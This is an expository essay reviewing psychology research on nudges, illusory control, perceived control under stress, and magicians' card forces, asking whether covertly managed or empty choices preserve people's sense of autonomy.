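# Whether disclosed or illusory choices preserve the sense of autonomy

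## What a sense of autonomy is, and how choices can be managed

The sense of autonomy is a person's feeling that their choices are their own and that they endorse them. Psychologists study it because it seems important to how well people live. It is also a practical issue because people make many everyday choices using forms, menus and screens that others designed.

Suppose a woman signs up with an electricity company online, and the form has a pre-ticked box for renewable electricity at $4 a month extra. She could untick it with one click, but she leaves it and pays the $4. Now suppose the company had added a line under the box saying, "We ticked this for you because more people choose renewable power when we do." Her options and the prices would be the same, but the company would have told her that it wanted a particular answer and set up the form to get it. She might feel less free with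 the note, because she can see that someone is trying to steer her, or freer, because the company was honest with her and she can overrule its choice. If she gets no note and feels entirely free, it is unclear how much that feeling is worth.

The tick is a *default*, the option a person gets if they do nothing. Defaults are one part of *choice architecture*, the way options are selected, ordered and presented to a person who chooses. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) call whoever arranges the options a choice architect, and point out that every choice is made in a setting whose features can sway it, whether or not the chooser notices them. A *nudge* is a change in choice architecture that shifts what people choose without forbidding options or changing incentives much. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularized the term, want choice architects to use nudges to help people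 make what they themselves would judge to be better choices.

*Libertarian Paternalism and the "Yeah, Whatever" Heuristic*, a blog post on the ideas in the book *Nudge*, gives two reasons why a pre-ticked box can make a difference even though it takes one click to untick. The first is inertia. People have a lot to think about, so they put off complicated decisions or decline to make them. The second is suggestion, since people may take the default as a hint about what to pick. The two reasons have different implications for autonomy. Two people can submit identical forms, but one who read the tick as advice and agreed with it has arguably made a choice, while one who never got round to looking at the box has not.

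### Autonomy as a psychological need

Much of the research on the sense of autonomy draws on self-determination theory, a theory of human motivation developed by the psychologists Deci and Ryan. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000), they argue that people have three innate psychological needs: competence (being effective), relatedness (being close to others) and autonomy. They compare these to a plant's need for water, because people do well when the needs are met and deteriorate when they aren't, whether or not they consciously value them. They also claim that nobody develops healthily if any of the three is neglected.

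That claim is strong and hard to test, because a defender can always reply that someone who seems to be a counterexample is less healthy than they look. The weaker claim has better support. *From happiness to meaning*, a systematic review of quantitative work in positive psychology, describes decades of research across cultures in which satisfaction of the three needs predicted well-being and frustration of them predicted the opposite, though this does not show that satisfying them is necessary for well-being.

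In this theory, autonomy means volition, or acting in a way that fits one's sense of who one is. Ryan and Deci, in *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006), contrast it with heteronomy, which is regulation without the person's own endorsement. People can endorse an action without enjoying it. *Motivational Resources of Agency in Adolescents’ Career Development in Postsecondary Transition*, an article about young people choosing careers, sets out how the theory grades motives. A student might train as a nurse because she loves the work, because she thinks it is worth doing, or because she would feel guilty if she quit. Guilt counts as the least autonomous of these motives, even though it comes from inside her. Similarly, a customer who leaves the box ticked because he cares about emissions is acting autonomously, even though he didn't tick it himself. He is acting under internal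 pressure if he leaves it ticked because unticking it would make him feel like a bad person.

This is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word, and Deci and Ryan complain that even psychologists confuse autonomy with independence. Laypeople connect the two. In *Grassroots Autonomy*, a study of how ordinary people understand the term, raters could tell examples of high autonomy from examples of low autonomy by how independent of others the person was. In self-determination theory, dependence means reliance, and people may rely on others willingly or have independence forced on them by circumstances. They are more likely to depend on those who support their autonomy. So being looked after conflicts with the need for autonomy only when the person does not go along with it willingly.

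The number of options is a separate matter. Deci and Ryan cite experiments in which offering people a choice increased their interest in a task, so options help. But a person may embrace the only option they have, or feel lost among forty. For this reason, researchers who study decisions sometimes measure feeling free and feeling overwhelmed separately. In *Factors associated with parents’ hesitancy to vaccinate their children against COVID-19*, parents rated statements such as "I felt free to make my own decision" on one scale and statements about feeling overwhelmed on another, which was meant to capture having too many choices.

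Autonomy is probably most easily confused with control over outcomes. Someone who gets a dollar for every puzzle she solves has excellent control over the outcome, since more puzzles mean more dollars. Yet in the experiments that Deci and Ryan review, rewards of this kind made people less interested in the activity for its own sake. Deci and Ryan's explanation is that people come to feel controlled by the reward and stop seeing themselves as the origin of what they do. Threats, deadlines and surveillance had similar effects. Deci and Ryan rely on a meta-analysis of 128 studies, which they co-authored, and dismiss as fatally flawed an earlier one by Eisenberger and Cameron, who had called the reward effect largely a myth. They concede that the effect remains controversial. Whichever side is right, autonomy is distinct from control over outcomes. People can also have autonomy without such control,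 as when voters wholly endorse a vote that has almost no chance of changing the result.

### Feeling free and being free

*Actual autonomy* is whether a person directs their own choices, regardless of how they feel. A person's sense of autonomy can be mistaken in either direction. An employee picks a pension fund from a list of five and feels that the decision was all his, not knowing that his employer left out every fund that paid the employer no commission. A manager who decides everything in her department may feel controlled by events all day.

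Deci and Ryan can be read as saying either that people need to be autonomous or that they need only feel autonomous. They describe autonomy as an "experience of integration and freedom", which suggests that the feeling is enough. They also cite an experiment in which people competed at solving puzzles. Those whom the experimenters pressured to win lost interest in the puzzles, and the participants' own perceptions of their autonomy accounted for the loss. On this reading, secretly managing someone's choices would leave the need fully met as long as the person still felt autonomous.

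But the same article gives a reason to be cautious about taking contentment at face value. A hungry person looks harder for food the longer he goes without, but Deci and Ryan write that people more readily adapt to an unmet psychological need. They comply, defy, or give up and act helpless, and they find substitutes for what they are missing. Deci and Ryan expect these adaptations to damage vitality and health even in people who claim to value them. If that is right, a person who has adapted to having no say might report being satisfied and still be worse off. Ordinary life offers little evidence on which reading is correct, because feeling free and being free mostly go together. The two differ when someone else has arranged the choice, especially if the choice has no effect.

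The disagreement is ethical as well as psychological. No questionnaire can show that a nudge respected autonomy if autonomy is a fact about how a decision came about, but people's answers are close to decisive if they are the best judges of their own freedom. The sensible position seems to be that the answers are evidence, but that a high score is weaker evidence than it looks because people tend to see themselves as the source of what they do.

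### Four ways to arrange a choice

A *managed choice* is any choice whose options or consequences another party has arranged. Managed choices differ in whether they have any effect and whether the manager is open about the arrangement.

| | Open management | Hidden management |
|---|---|---|
| **The choice has a real effect** | Disclosed default; sandboxed choice with stated limits | Covert nudge; sandboxed choice with concealed limits |
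| **The choice has no effect** | Button labelled as a dummy | Dummy button that looks like a working one |

The electricity form is a disclosed default with the note and a covert nudge without it, at least for a customer who does not guess what the tick is for. A dummy button might be an office thermostat that isn't connected to anything. Staff who turn it and feel warmer have *illusory control*, a belief that one's action affects an outcome when it does not. People also openly offer choices that have no effect. Parents clip toy steering wheels to car seats, and some video games have branching conversations that regular players know all lead to the same ending.

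A *sandboxed choice* has real effects, but only inside limits the chooser cannot change. Suppose a landlord lets a tenant paint the flat in any of six colours. If the tenant picks green, the walls turn green. The management is open if the lease states the rule, and hidden if the landlord removed the dark colours before handing over the chart. In the hidden case, the tenant may wrongly believe that she could have had any colour in the shop, but her choice of green over blue is genuine either way. A sandbox can contain many real choices without giving the chooser any say over its limits, so whether a choice is real or illusory depends on which choice one is asking about.

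Disclosure also comes in degrees. A company can admit only that it ticked the box, or it can go on to give its purpose or explain how ticking boxes changes what people do. Even when the company discloses what it did, a customer who scrolls past the note is still subject to *covert steering*, which is influence on a choice that the chooser does not notice. Experimenters therefore need to check whether people took in a disclosure, as well as whether they received one.

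### How researchers measure it

The most direct way to measure a sense of autonomy is to let people choose and then have them rate statements about how it felt. This measures *experienced autonomy*, or how free people report feeling in a situation. *Expected autonomy* is how free they predict they would feel, which researchers measure by describing the situation without having people choose. One scale used by nudge researchers has six items about being in control of the decision and making it deliberately. Another has four items, adapted from an exercise questionnaire, about whether the choice expresses who the person is. Results from the two scales are not interchangeable, because people can feel fully in control of a decision that expresses little about them, such as whether to print on both sides of the paper.

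Researchers often also measure people's satisfaction with their choice, sometimes with a single question and sometimes with reverse-scored statements about regret. This measure is useful but easy to over-interpret, because people can be pleased with what they got even if they had little say in it.

Perceived threat to freedom is the judgement that someone is trying to influence or restrict one's choice. It is usually measured with a four-item scale by the communication researchers Dillard and Shen. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* (Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues, 2021) gives the wording. People rate how far they agree that a message "threatened my freedom to choose", and that it tried to make a decision for them, manipulate them and pressure them. In nudge experiments, the items refer to how the choice was set up instead of to a message.

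Three of these four items are about what somebody *tried* to do. A person can agree with all three and still think that the attempt failed or was acceptable. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, an experiment on campaign images, used only those three, because earlier studies by the same researchers had shown that three were enough for a reliable estimate. That is statistically reasonable, but the resulting score measures only perceived attempts. The note under the ticked box should therefore raise the score even among customers who don't care, because it tells them that the company was trying to influence them, and agreeing shows only that they read it.

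Some experimenters therefore ask separately whether people object to the arrangement. Reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that seems threatened or lost, is another distinct response, which Hachaturyan and colleagues measured through anger and negative thoughts. Their results show that such measures can diverge widely. They randomly assigned 4,013 adults in Britain to watch a short cartoon about sunscreen, earthquakes or cutting down on sugar. The sugar cartoon had three versions, each with a different narrator. All ratings ran from 1 to 5.

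| Video | Perceived threat to freedom | Anger and negative thoughts | Agreement with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar (three versions) | 2.20–2.34 | 1.95–2.03 | 4.14–4.22 |
| Sunscreen | 1.83 | 1.76 | 4.28 |
| Earthquakes | 1.46 | 1.56 | 3.79 |

Viewers sensed clearly more pressure in the sugar video than in the sunscreen one and were somewhat more annoyed by it, but they agreed with it almost as much. The earthquake video recommended nothing, so its agreement score means little. These are group averages, and the viewers were watching a cartoon, not making a choice. Still, noticing an attempt to influence them evidently did not stop most people from endorsing its aim.

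The opposite mistake is to treat resistance as a sign of autonomy. Pavey and Sparks, in *Reactance, autonomy and the paths to persuasion*, note that people sometimes confuse autonomy with reactance, although autonomy is usually associated with weighing things openly and reactance with resisting persuasion. Someone who unticks the box only because the company ticked it is still letting the company determine her answer.

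So a customer who reads the note might report a fairly high threat to freedom, no objection, high autonomy and high satisfaction, and these answers would be consistent. A customer without the note would probably report a low threat and high autonomy, but so would someone whom nobody had tried to influence, so these scales can't distinguish successfully concealed influence from no influence.

The scales also usually cover one decision, which people rate soon after making it, whereas Deci and Ryan describe what people need over a lifetime. This difference matters most for an *AI custodian*, a hypothetical AI that keeps humans safe and provided for while holding all decisive power, as in some of the futures sketched by the physicist Max Tegmark. It would manage every part of life permanently, so a result about a single decision is informative only to the extent that it would hold over decades,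 among people who could not leave.

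## Laboratory experiments on choices that change little or nothing

Lotteries are convenient for studying choices that have no effect, because every ticket has the same chance of winning. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) predicted that people would become too confident in a game of chance if it looked like a game of skill, for instance if it included a competitor, familiar materials, something to do or a choice.

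In the best known of her six experiments, Langer sold $1 lottery tickets to 53 office workers. The tickets were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people picked their own card, and the experimenter handed a card to each of the other 26. Shortly before the draw, Langer asked each person what they would sell their ticket for. People who had picked their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

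Langer also held a raffle with 26 tickets, which bore either letters of the alphabet or unfamiliar symbols. Again, some people picked their ticket and others got one at random. Two days before the draw, an experimenter phoned to offer a swap for a ticket with a better chance of winning, 1 in 21. People were less likely to accept if they had picked their own ticket or if it bore familiar letters, according to *Information about objective probability of a lottery and the illusion of control* (Chodzyńska and Polak, 2020), which reports a later experiment based on Langer's.

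Learning their numbers gradually, like having a choice, made people more likely to keep their lottery tickets. In another lottery, some people learned their three numbers one at a time over several days, while others learned all three at once. Clark and Wohl (2021) report in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* that when Langer offered everyone a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds, 64% of those who had learned their numbers gradually kept the worse ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

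*Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (Stefan and David, 2013) is a meta-analysis of the many experiments that followed Langer's. The average effect was 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75), which means that the average person in the condition meant to produce an illusion would score higher than about 73% of the comparison group. But this figure covers several supposed causes of the illusion, of which choice is only one. Stefan and David also warn that researchers measured the illusion in such different ways that they may not all have been studying the same thing.

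### What the asking prices measured

Overconfidence could explain an asking price of $8.67, but so could liking the player on the card or dreading seeing the ticket win after selling it. The size of the price is also a reason to doubt that overconfidence explains it. The prize was $53, so a ticket with a 1 in 53 chance was worth $1, and $8.67 would be a fair price only for a ticket with a 16% chance. It is hard to believe that the average office worker thought picking a football player had improved the odds that much.

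In a more direct test, reported in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*, Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996) gave 61 engineering students lottery tickets that none of them had chosen, and offered an expensive truffle to anyone who would swap with a classmate. Thirty-six refused. Only five of the 36 thought their own ticket was more likely to win, and four thought it was less likely to. When Bar-Hillel and Neter made the same kind of offer with pens, over 90% of students agreed.

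They attribute this reluctance to regret, because a ticket, unlike a pen, can turn out to be the winner after its owner gives it away. However, their attempts to vary the amount of regret gave confusing results. In one experiment, 74% of students were willing to swap when the whole class would find out who had given up the winning ticket, but only 36% when only the former owner would know. Regret may therefore not be the right explanation. Either way, people's reluctance to part with a ticket is poor evidence that they think it will win.

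Langer's price difference also failed to appear in four experiments that Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber ran in 1995. *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a statistician's blog post about the failures, quotes the researchers' conclusion that it was an open question whether the effect existed, and that it was highly volatile if it did.

Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, thought this was hasty. They had reproduced the effect with American participants, and suggested that the Austrians in the failed experiments might differ culturally. They also cited an experiment in which Wortman put two marbles, standing for a good prize and a bad prize, into a coffee can. People who drew a marble without looking felt more able to influence its colour than people for whom the experimenter drew. This is better evidence than a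 selling price because Wortman asked about influence directly. Wohl and Enzle (2002), in *The deployment of personal luck*, found that having a choice in a game of chance made people feel luckier and more likely to win.

### Seventeen experiments on choice alone

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran the largest test, reported in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people, most of them online, and preregistered each one, recording their plans before collecting the data. They say they initially expected the effect to be robust.

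In the first two experiments, people either picked three numbers from one to six or got three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of theirs. In the first, people who picked their numbers rated their likelihood of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and people who got random numbers rated it at 5.45. The second asked how confident people felt, and both groups averaged 4.54 out of 7. Picking before or after the computer had drawn the winning number made no difference.

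The researchers then gave people 50 cents and let them bet as much of it as they liked on their number. Both groups bet 21 cents on average. The results were similar with a roulette wheel, with odds that were hard to work out, and with odds that the researchers left vague. In the first nine experiments, none of the 95% intervals for the effect of choice went above 0.35 standard deviations, well below the meta-analysis's average of 0.62. This suggests that choice contributes little to that average, but it does not contradict Stefan and David, who also counted other causes.

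To check whether their measures were too crude to detect an effect, Klusowski and colleagues ran a lottery in two versions. In one, each of the six numbers had a 35% chance of winning. In the other, the chances ranged from 10% for the number one to 60% for the number six, so people who could choose had a real advantage. They did the same with pictures of six identical-looking chocolates, shown with or without flavour labels.

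| | People who chose | People who got one at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average bet, equal odds | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Average bet, unequal odds | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Predicted satisfaction (1–9), unlabelled chocolates | 6.37 | 6.19 |
| Predicted satisfaction (1–9), labelled chocolates | 7.84 | 6.04 |

So the measures did respond to choice when choosing helped people get something better. The evidence from the lottery is fairly weak, since the difference between its two versions was only just statistically significant. The evidence from the chocolates is very strong. Being able to choose a labelled chocolate raised predicted satisfaction by 1.8 points, while the 0.18-point difference for unlabelled ones could easily be chance.

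Another of the chocolate experiments comes closer to a dummy thermostat, because the people choosing did not know that their options were all the same. The researchers put four identical-looking chocolates in front of them and said that the flavours might differ, but all four were plain dark chocolate. People who chose a chocolate rated it 7.11 out of 9 after eating it, and those who got one at random rated theirs 7.00, which is no real difference. The researchers also let a separate group of 152 people decide whether to choose at all, and 69% preferred to have a chocolate picked for them.

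These results concern expected success and satisfaction; Klusowski and colleagues did not ask participants how free they felt. Their experiments undermine the idea that being given a choice that doesn't affect the outcome makes people think they have power over it.

### How choosers can look deluded when choosing did nothing

Klusowski and colleagues found no illusion in 11 experiments, then found a difference when they asked people to estimate their chances as percentages. They hid $1 in one of several identical-looking boxes, and people either chose a box or got one at random. With three boxes, people who chose gave their own box an average 35.6% chance of holding the dollar, compared with 32.1% among people who didn't choose. The gaps were smaller with two boxes and with four, but in the same direction.

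About four in five people estimated their box's chance exactly right, so a minority produced the whole of this small effect. It looks like an illusion of control, but the researchers suspected that the minority had favourite boxes from the start.

Invented numbers make the suspicion easier to follow. Take 100 people who face three boxes. Eighty of them think that the boxes are equally likely to win. The other 20 already believe, before they pick anything, that one box has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each. If everyone chooses, the 20 take their favourites and report 50%, while the 80 take any box and report 33.3%. The average is

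(20 × 50% + 80 × 33.3%) ÷ 100 = 36.7%.

Now suppose a computer hands out the boxes at random. Each of the 20 has a one in three chance of getting the favourite, so as a group they report (50% + 25% + 25%) ÷ 3 = 33.3% on average. The 80 also report 33.3%, so that is the average for all 100. The choosers are therefore 3.3 points more confident on average, about as much as in the real three-box experiment, because choosing let people with a false belief act on it, without changing what anyone believed.

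Researchers can tell this apart from a real illusion by looking at the box each person rates highest, whether or not it is the one they got. In the invented example, that box's rating averages 36.7% before anyone picks, and it stays at 36.7% whether people then choose a box or get one at random. If choosing created an illusion, the average would be higher among people who had just chosen. Klusowski and colleagues made this comparison in their last two experiments.

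| Average chance given to the highest-rated box | Before getting a box | After choosing | After getting one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 16 | 39.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| Experiment 17 | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.6% |

In both experiments, the figure was lowest after choosing. Between a quarter and a third of people gave the boxes unequal chances, even though the researchers had told them the chances were equal.

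These two experiments barely reproduced the effect they were meant to explain. People who chose gave their own box a chance of 35.6% in one experiment and 36.2% in the other, against 34.6% and 35.8% for people who didn't choose, and neither gap was statistically significant. So the explanation fits the earlier gaps well but has not been proved to account for them. Still, nothing in the data suggests that choosing made anyone more confident.

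### Gamblers and superstition

Clark and Wohl, who study gambling, replied that the 17 experiments show convincingly that choosing by itself changes very little. They recalled that the Canadian psychologist Robert Ladouceur's team had struggled to reproduce Langer's effects with coin tosses and dice. But they wondered whether Klusowski and colleagues had attacked a straw man. Real lottery players choose family birthdays, or avoid runs such as 1-2-3-4-5-6 because they think runs are less likely to win. Here too, their beliefs come before the choice. Clark and Wohl think choice is one of several things that can amplify an almost magical belief that the game involves more than chance, a view they consider close to Langer's.

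Both sides accept that some people bring false beliefs to a lottery. They still disagree about whether choosing strengthens those beliefs or just gives people an opportunity to act on them.

*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the last of the 17 experiments with 3,064 Americans, about five times as many people as before. Of the people who had chosen a box, 22.0% gave the three boxes unequal chances, compared with 22.2% of those who had received one at random and 20.7% of those who had no box yet. Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, favoured "choice has no effect" over "choice has an effect" by 50 to 1 in the comparison of choosers with people who got a random box, and by 22 to 1 in the comparison of choosers with people who had no box yet.

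The people with false beliefs tended to be superstitious, agreeing, for example, that horoscopes are right too often for it to be a coincidence. Gamblers with more symptoms of problem gambling were also more likely to have false beliefs, but having gambled in the past year made no difference by itself. An exploratory analysis showed a link between superstition and the chance people gave their own box. The evidence for this link was strongest among people who had chosen, as one would expect if superstitious people use a choice to get the box they already favour. The experiment involved a single draw for $1, and Monson and colleagues allow that choice might matter more in a game people play for longer or care more about.

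Other things can also make people overrate their control. Langer and Roth found in 1975 that people who guessed coin tosses thought they were better at it if their correct guesses came early. Eben and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, reproduced this online with 289 people, although the effect was smaller. Early success is some evidence of skill, though misleading, while choosing a box is none. Clark and Wohl also describe slot machines with a button for stopping the reels. The machine has already settled the result by then, but many gamblers feel that they caused a win when they stopped the reels themselves.

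Telling people the true odds only partly corrects their belief that they will win. Chodzyńska and Polak had 120 Polish students each choose one of 25 cards, one of which would win, and then rate how much they believed that they would win, from 0% to 100%. The average was 40%. Among students who had also read, in bold red text, that the probability of winning was 4%, the average was 22%, still more than five times the true figure. Some of that excess may be hope, as the question was about belief in winning and not strictly about odds. Since every student chose a card, the experiment can't show whether choosing affected their belief.

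### Believing that you could stop it

In the lottery experiments, researchers gave people a choice and checked whether this made them believe they had control. In experiments on stress, researchers instead create that belief, usually by telling people something, and then see how it affects them.

In 1970, Geer, Davison and Gatchel gave volunteers a series of six-second electric shocks and had them press a switch as soon as each one began. They then told half the volunteers that pressing fast enough would cut the remaining shocks to three seconds, and told the other half only that the remaining shocks would be shorter. Everyone got three-second shocks, however fast they pressed. Volunteers who believed that their own speed had shortened the shocks showed less bodily arousal, which the researchers measured by how well the skin conducted electricity.

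Around the same time, David Glass and Jerome Singer studied people who worked while loud noise went on and off unpredictably. They told some participants they could stop the noise with a switch if it became too much. Hardly anyone used the switch, but people who had believed they could control the noise showed weaker after-effects once it was over. Klein, Faraday and Quigley (2004), in *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress*, summarize the usual after-effects as less tolerance for frustration, less persistence and worse performance.

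The criticism of the lottery studies doesn't apply to the shock and noise experiments. In a lottery, people with a favourite box can choose it, so those who choose and those who don't end up with boxes that they rate differently. In each of these experiments, everyone went through the same shocks or noise, and the researchers chose at random who would believe in the switch, which should have spread optimists and pessimists evenly across the groups. The researchers also measured sweat and persistence rather than prices or bets, which people might set with regret in mind.

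The shock experiment is better evidence about illusions than the noise experiments. The volunteers who received shocks had a false belief, which the researchers had to lie to create. The lie was easy to believe because the shocks did get shorter. In the noise experiments, if the switch would have worked, the people who had it were right to believe they had control, because they had a real option that they chose not to use.

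Clark and Wohl describe an experiment that is a better parallel to the dummy thermostat. People with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause severe anxiety. Researchers gave some of them a dial and told them it could lower the level of the gas. The dial did nothing, but patients who had it reported less anxiety and fewer symptoms of panic.

It is less clear why the belief helps. Predictability may be part of the reason, since Klein and colleagues note that after-effects were also weaker when the noise was predictable. *Controllability and human stress* (1979), a review of the early research, offers a "minimax" explanation, in which people who control something unpleasant attribute their relief to their own response. They expect to be able to repeat that response, so they are confident that things can't get worse than a certain point. This would explain why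 an unused switch works as well as a used one. It also suggests that a false belief in control is fragile, because the comfort depends on the switch seeming to work if pressed.

The general finding has been replicated in various forms. Researchers have found similar after-effects with electric shock and with bureaucratic frustration, and giving people more control reduces them. *Effects of personal causation and perceived control* (Sherrod, Hage and colleagues, 1977) compared people who could start a noise, stop it or do both, and concluded that more control was better. *Sense of control buffers against stress* used two large online samples and a task in which people had to stop a wheel. Changing the task's difficulty and controllability changed how much control people felt they had, and a sense of control made them less vulnerable to stress. However, people's actual control could also vary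 in that task, so the study supports the general claim about control better than the claim about illusory control. The shock experiment was small and, unlike Langer's lotteries, doesn't seem to have had a large preregistered replication.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they appear to. An empty choice does not seem to persuade people that they are in control, but people who believe they are in control, whatever the reason, cope better with pain and noise. Someone who wanted to calm people with a choice that did nothing would therefore have to convince them that it did something. Even then, the experiments have shown only that this belief lowers stress, and not that it strengthens the sense of autonomy.

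### Choosing from a list and choosing how to act

Most everyday managed choices have some effect. For example, when a teacher lets pupils pick one of three essay topics, they write about the topic they pick. Educational psychologists have studied such sandboxed choices to learn whether they make pupils more willing to work.

In experiments published in 2003, Reeve, Nix and Hamm distinguished *option choice* from *action choice*. Option choice is selecting from a list that someone else drew up. Action choice is continuing to decide how to go about a task while doing it, such as where to start, how fast to go and when to move on. Students who picked puzzles from a list felt hardly more self-determined than students who were assigned puzzles, and were hardly more interested in them. Action choice raised both interest and the feeling of self-determination. The researchers also concluded that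 self-determination consists mainly of feeling willing and feeling that one's actions start with oneself. The perception of having options fitted this concept less well.

A tenant who can pick from six paint colours has option choice. If she can also decide whether to paint, which rooms to paint and when, she has action choice too, although the landlord still controls the colours. If Reeve and colleagues are right, action choice should do more for her sense of autonomy than six more colours would.

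Results for option choice are more favourable in the wider literature. Patall, Cooper and Robinson combined 41 studies in a 2008 meta-analysis and found that giving people choices increased intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in an activity for its own sake, by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also increased effort, performance and people's sense of competence. The benefit for motivation was largest when the choice had nothing to do with the substance of the task, such as what colour of pen to use. Two to four choices in a row also worked better than one.

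This is compatible with the chocolate finding if trivial choices help because people like getting what they want, even in small things. A child who picks the green pen gets a green pen, whereas choosing between identical chocolates makes no difference to what a person gets. The benefit was larger when researchers compared choice with the most controlling alternatives, such as an experimenter who openly dictated the option. Some of the apparent value of choosing may therefore have come from not being given orders. Children also benefited more than adults, so the average is a poor guide to how adults would respond.

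These studies mostly used brief tasks, and they measured interest in the task. Langer later tested small choices in a care home, where people live with the arrangement for much longer.

### Having a say without any influence

People can also take part in a decision by giving their opinion to whoever makes it, which researchers call *voice*. Voice may have no influence, most obviously when someone asks for an opinion after the decision is final.

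In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students were about to do a task for which the experimenter would set a goal. Some could give their views before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when it was too late to change the goal, still thought it fairer than did those who never spoke. Feeling that they had some control explained part of the benefit of being able to speak, but not all of it.

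So people seem to value being heard for its own sake, perhaps because it shows that someone respects them enough to listen. Unlike the false promise about the shocks, this did not require misleading anyone into thinking they had influence. But fairness is different from autonomy, since a student might find the procedure fair and still feel that the goal was the experimenter's and not her own.

Having a say can also leave people more resentful of a bad result than having no say, a *frustration effect* that Robert Folger and his colleagues described in the late 1970s. It is more likely if others agree that the result was unfair, or if people come to suspect that nobody was going to consider their views. The students in the 1990 experiment had little reason to feel cheated, since they commented once, on a minor matter, and could see that the goal was already set. An employee whose company consults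 her every year and ignores her each time has much more reason, and after a few years she might prefer not to be asked.

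## Experiments in which people are steered without noticing

An employee whose company consults her and then ignores her can find this out by comparing what she said with what the company did. Magicians arrange choices so that this comparison is hard to make. In a *force*, the magician decides in advance which card a spectator will end up with, but the spectator still feels that the choice was free. Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn distinguish two kinds of force in *The Magician's Choice*. A *decision force* influences which card the spectator picks, much as a covert nudge would. An *outcome force* lets the spectator pick anything, but the pick has no effect on the outcome, as with the dummy thermostat.

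### Influencing which card people pick

In *Influencing choice without awareness*, Olson, Amlani and colleagues (2015) tested a decision force called the riffle force. Olson, a professional magician, approached people on campuses and streets in Vancouver and invited them to join a brief psychology study. He asked each person to choose a card by glancing at one, then flipped through the whole deck in about half a second. One card stayed in view longer than the rest, and it was probably the only one the person could see clearly. Olson asked which card they had chosen and whether the choice had felt free before producing the card from somewhere unexpected, such as his pocket.

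Of 105 people, 103 named the card the magician had planned, and 91% of those said they had chosen freely. He also asked 61 of them why they had picked that card. Thirty-two had no reason. Ten gave reasons that could not have been right, mostly that the card was brightly coloured, even when it was black. The other 19 came close to the truth, saying they had clearly seen only one card or that theirs had stood out. Since only ten people in the whole experiment took the planned card and felt influenced, at least nine of these 19 must have felt free. They knew why they had picked the card but did not connect the reason with the magician.

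Some people may have said they felt free out of politeness, as several admitted afterwards that they had been nervous. Olson tried dressing differently, acting more relaxed and having an assistant ask the questions, but the results barely changed. A bigger limitation is that he had no comparison group choosing without a force. An earlier stage-magic experiment, *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?*, partly addresses this. Its force worked only 45% of the time, and people felt as free when it worked as when it didn't.

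The riffle force was much weaker on a computer. Forty-three students watched 28 rapid sequences of 26 cards. In each sequence, one card stayed on screen about three times as long as the others. The students chose that card 30% of the time, compared with about 4% expected by chance. Afterwards, 66% said they had chosen freely. When the researchers told them that one card had always stayed up longest, 60% said they had noticed, though few had mentioned it before.

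Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) tested a gentler decision force in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*. They laid four cards face down in a row and asked people to push one forward. The third card from the left is the easiest to reach with the right hand, and 52% of 200 people took it, about twice as many as expected by chance. These people felt as free as those who took another card, but about half of them would probably have taken the third card anyway, which weakens the comparison.

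In the second of the two experiments, 60% of participants took the third card when the experimenter said "push a card", but only 36% did when she asked them to choose a card and then push it. Participants also felt freer with the second wording, either because they sensed that they were deciding more deliberately or because the word "choose" suggested that they were free.

Pailhès and Kuhn, in *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, studied a technique by the illusionist Derren Brown for steering someone's choice of card. The performer asks someone to imagine a playing card while making gestures that suggest a diamond shape and the number three. Of 90 people, 17.8% named the three of diamonds, compared with none of 23 people who watched a version without the gestures. Those who named it rated their freedom at 83.5 out of 100, and the others at 80. Most people had noticed some of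 the gestures but did not think the gestures had influenced their choice. One person who picked a three explained, "I always seem to count in 3s, and diamond because I hate jewellery".

### Making the pick irrelevant

The criss-cross force is an outcome force that happens in full view:

1. The magician puts the card she wants on top of the deck before the trick begins.
2. The spectator lifts off as many cards as they like and puts them down beside the rest.
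3. The magician lays the bottom part of the deck across the top part, forming a cross.
4. She lifts the upper pile away and tells the spectator to take "their" card from the pile underneath, which is the card that was on top all along.

In *The apparent action causation* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020), 30 people went through this procedure. Another 30 got the card they had really cut to, because the experimenter stacked the piles the other way round. Only two people in the first group realised that their cut had made no difference. Both groups felt about equally in control of which card they got, with an average rating of 47 out of 100. The Bayes factor favoured "no difference" by 3.8 to 1, which is only moderate evidence.

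Pailhès and Kuhn then tried to expose the trick by numbering the backs of the cards, which showed that the final card was the original top card. Only 17% of the people who saw the cross worked it out. Even when the experimenter skipped the cross and pointed at the original top card, fewer than half worked it out. People expected to get the card they had cut to and assumed they had.

Equivoque, also known as the magician's choice, relies on an ambiguous instruction. The performer lays out four cards and asks the spectator to touch two, without ever saying whether touching a card means keeping it or discarding it. If the card the performer wants is among them, she removes the other two. If it isn't, she removes the two the spectator touched. She then asks the spectator to touch one of the remaining pair, and again removes whichever card she doesn't want.

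Pailhès and colleagues performed this on 97 people, none of whom saw through it. They then replaced the cards with four holiday destinations and steered everyone to Paris. For comparison, they told another group at the start that they would get Paris, and had them touch the destinations anyway. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| | Equivoque | Told in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Felt impact of their choices on the final destination | 61.8 | 44.3 |
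| Felt freedom to touch the destinations they wanted | 87.1 | 76.1 |

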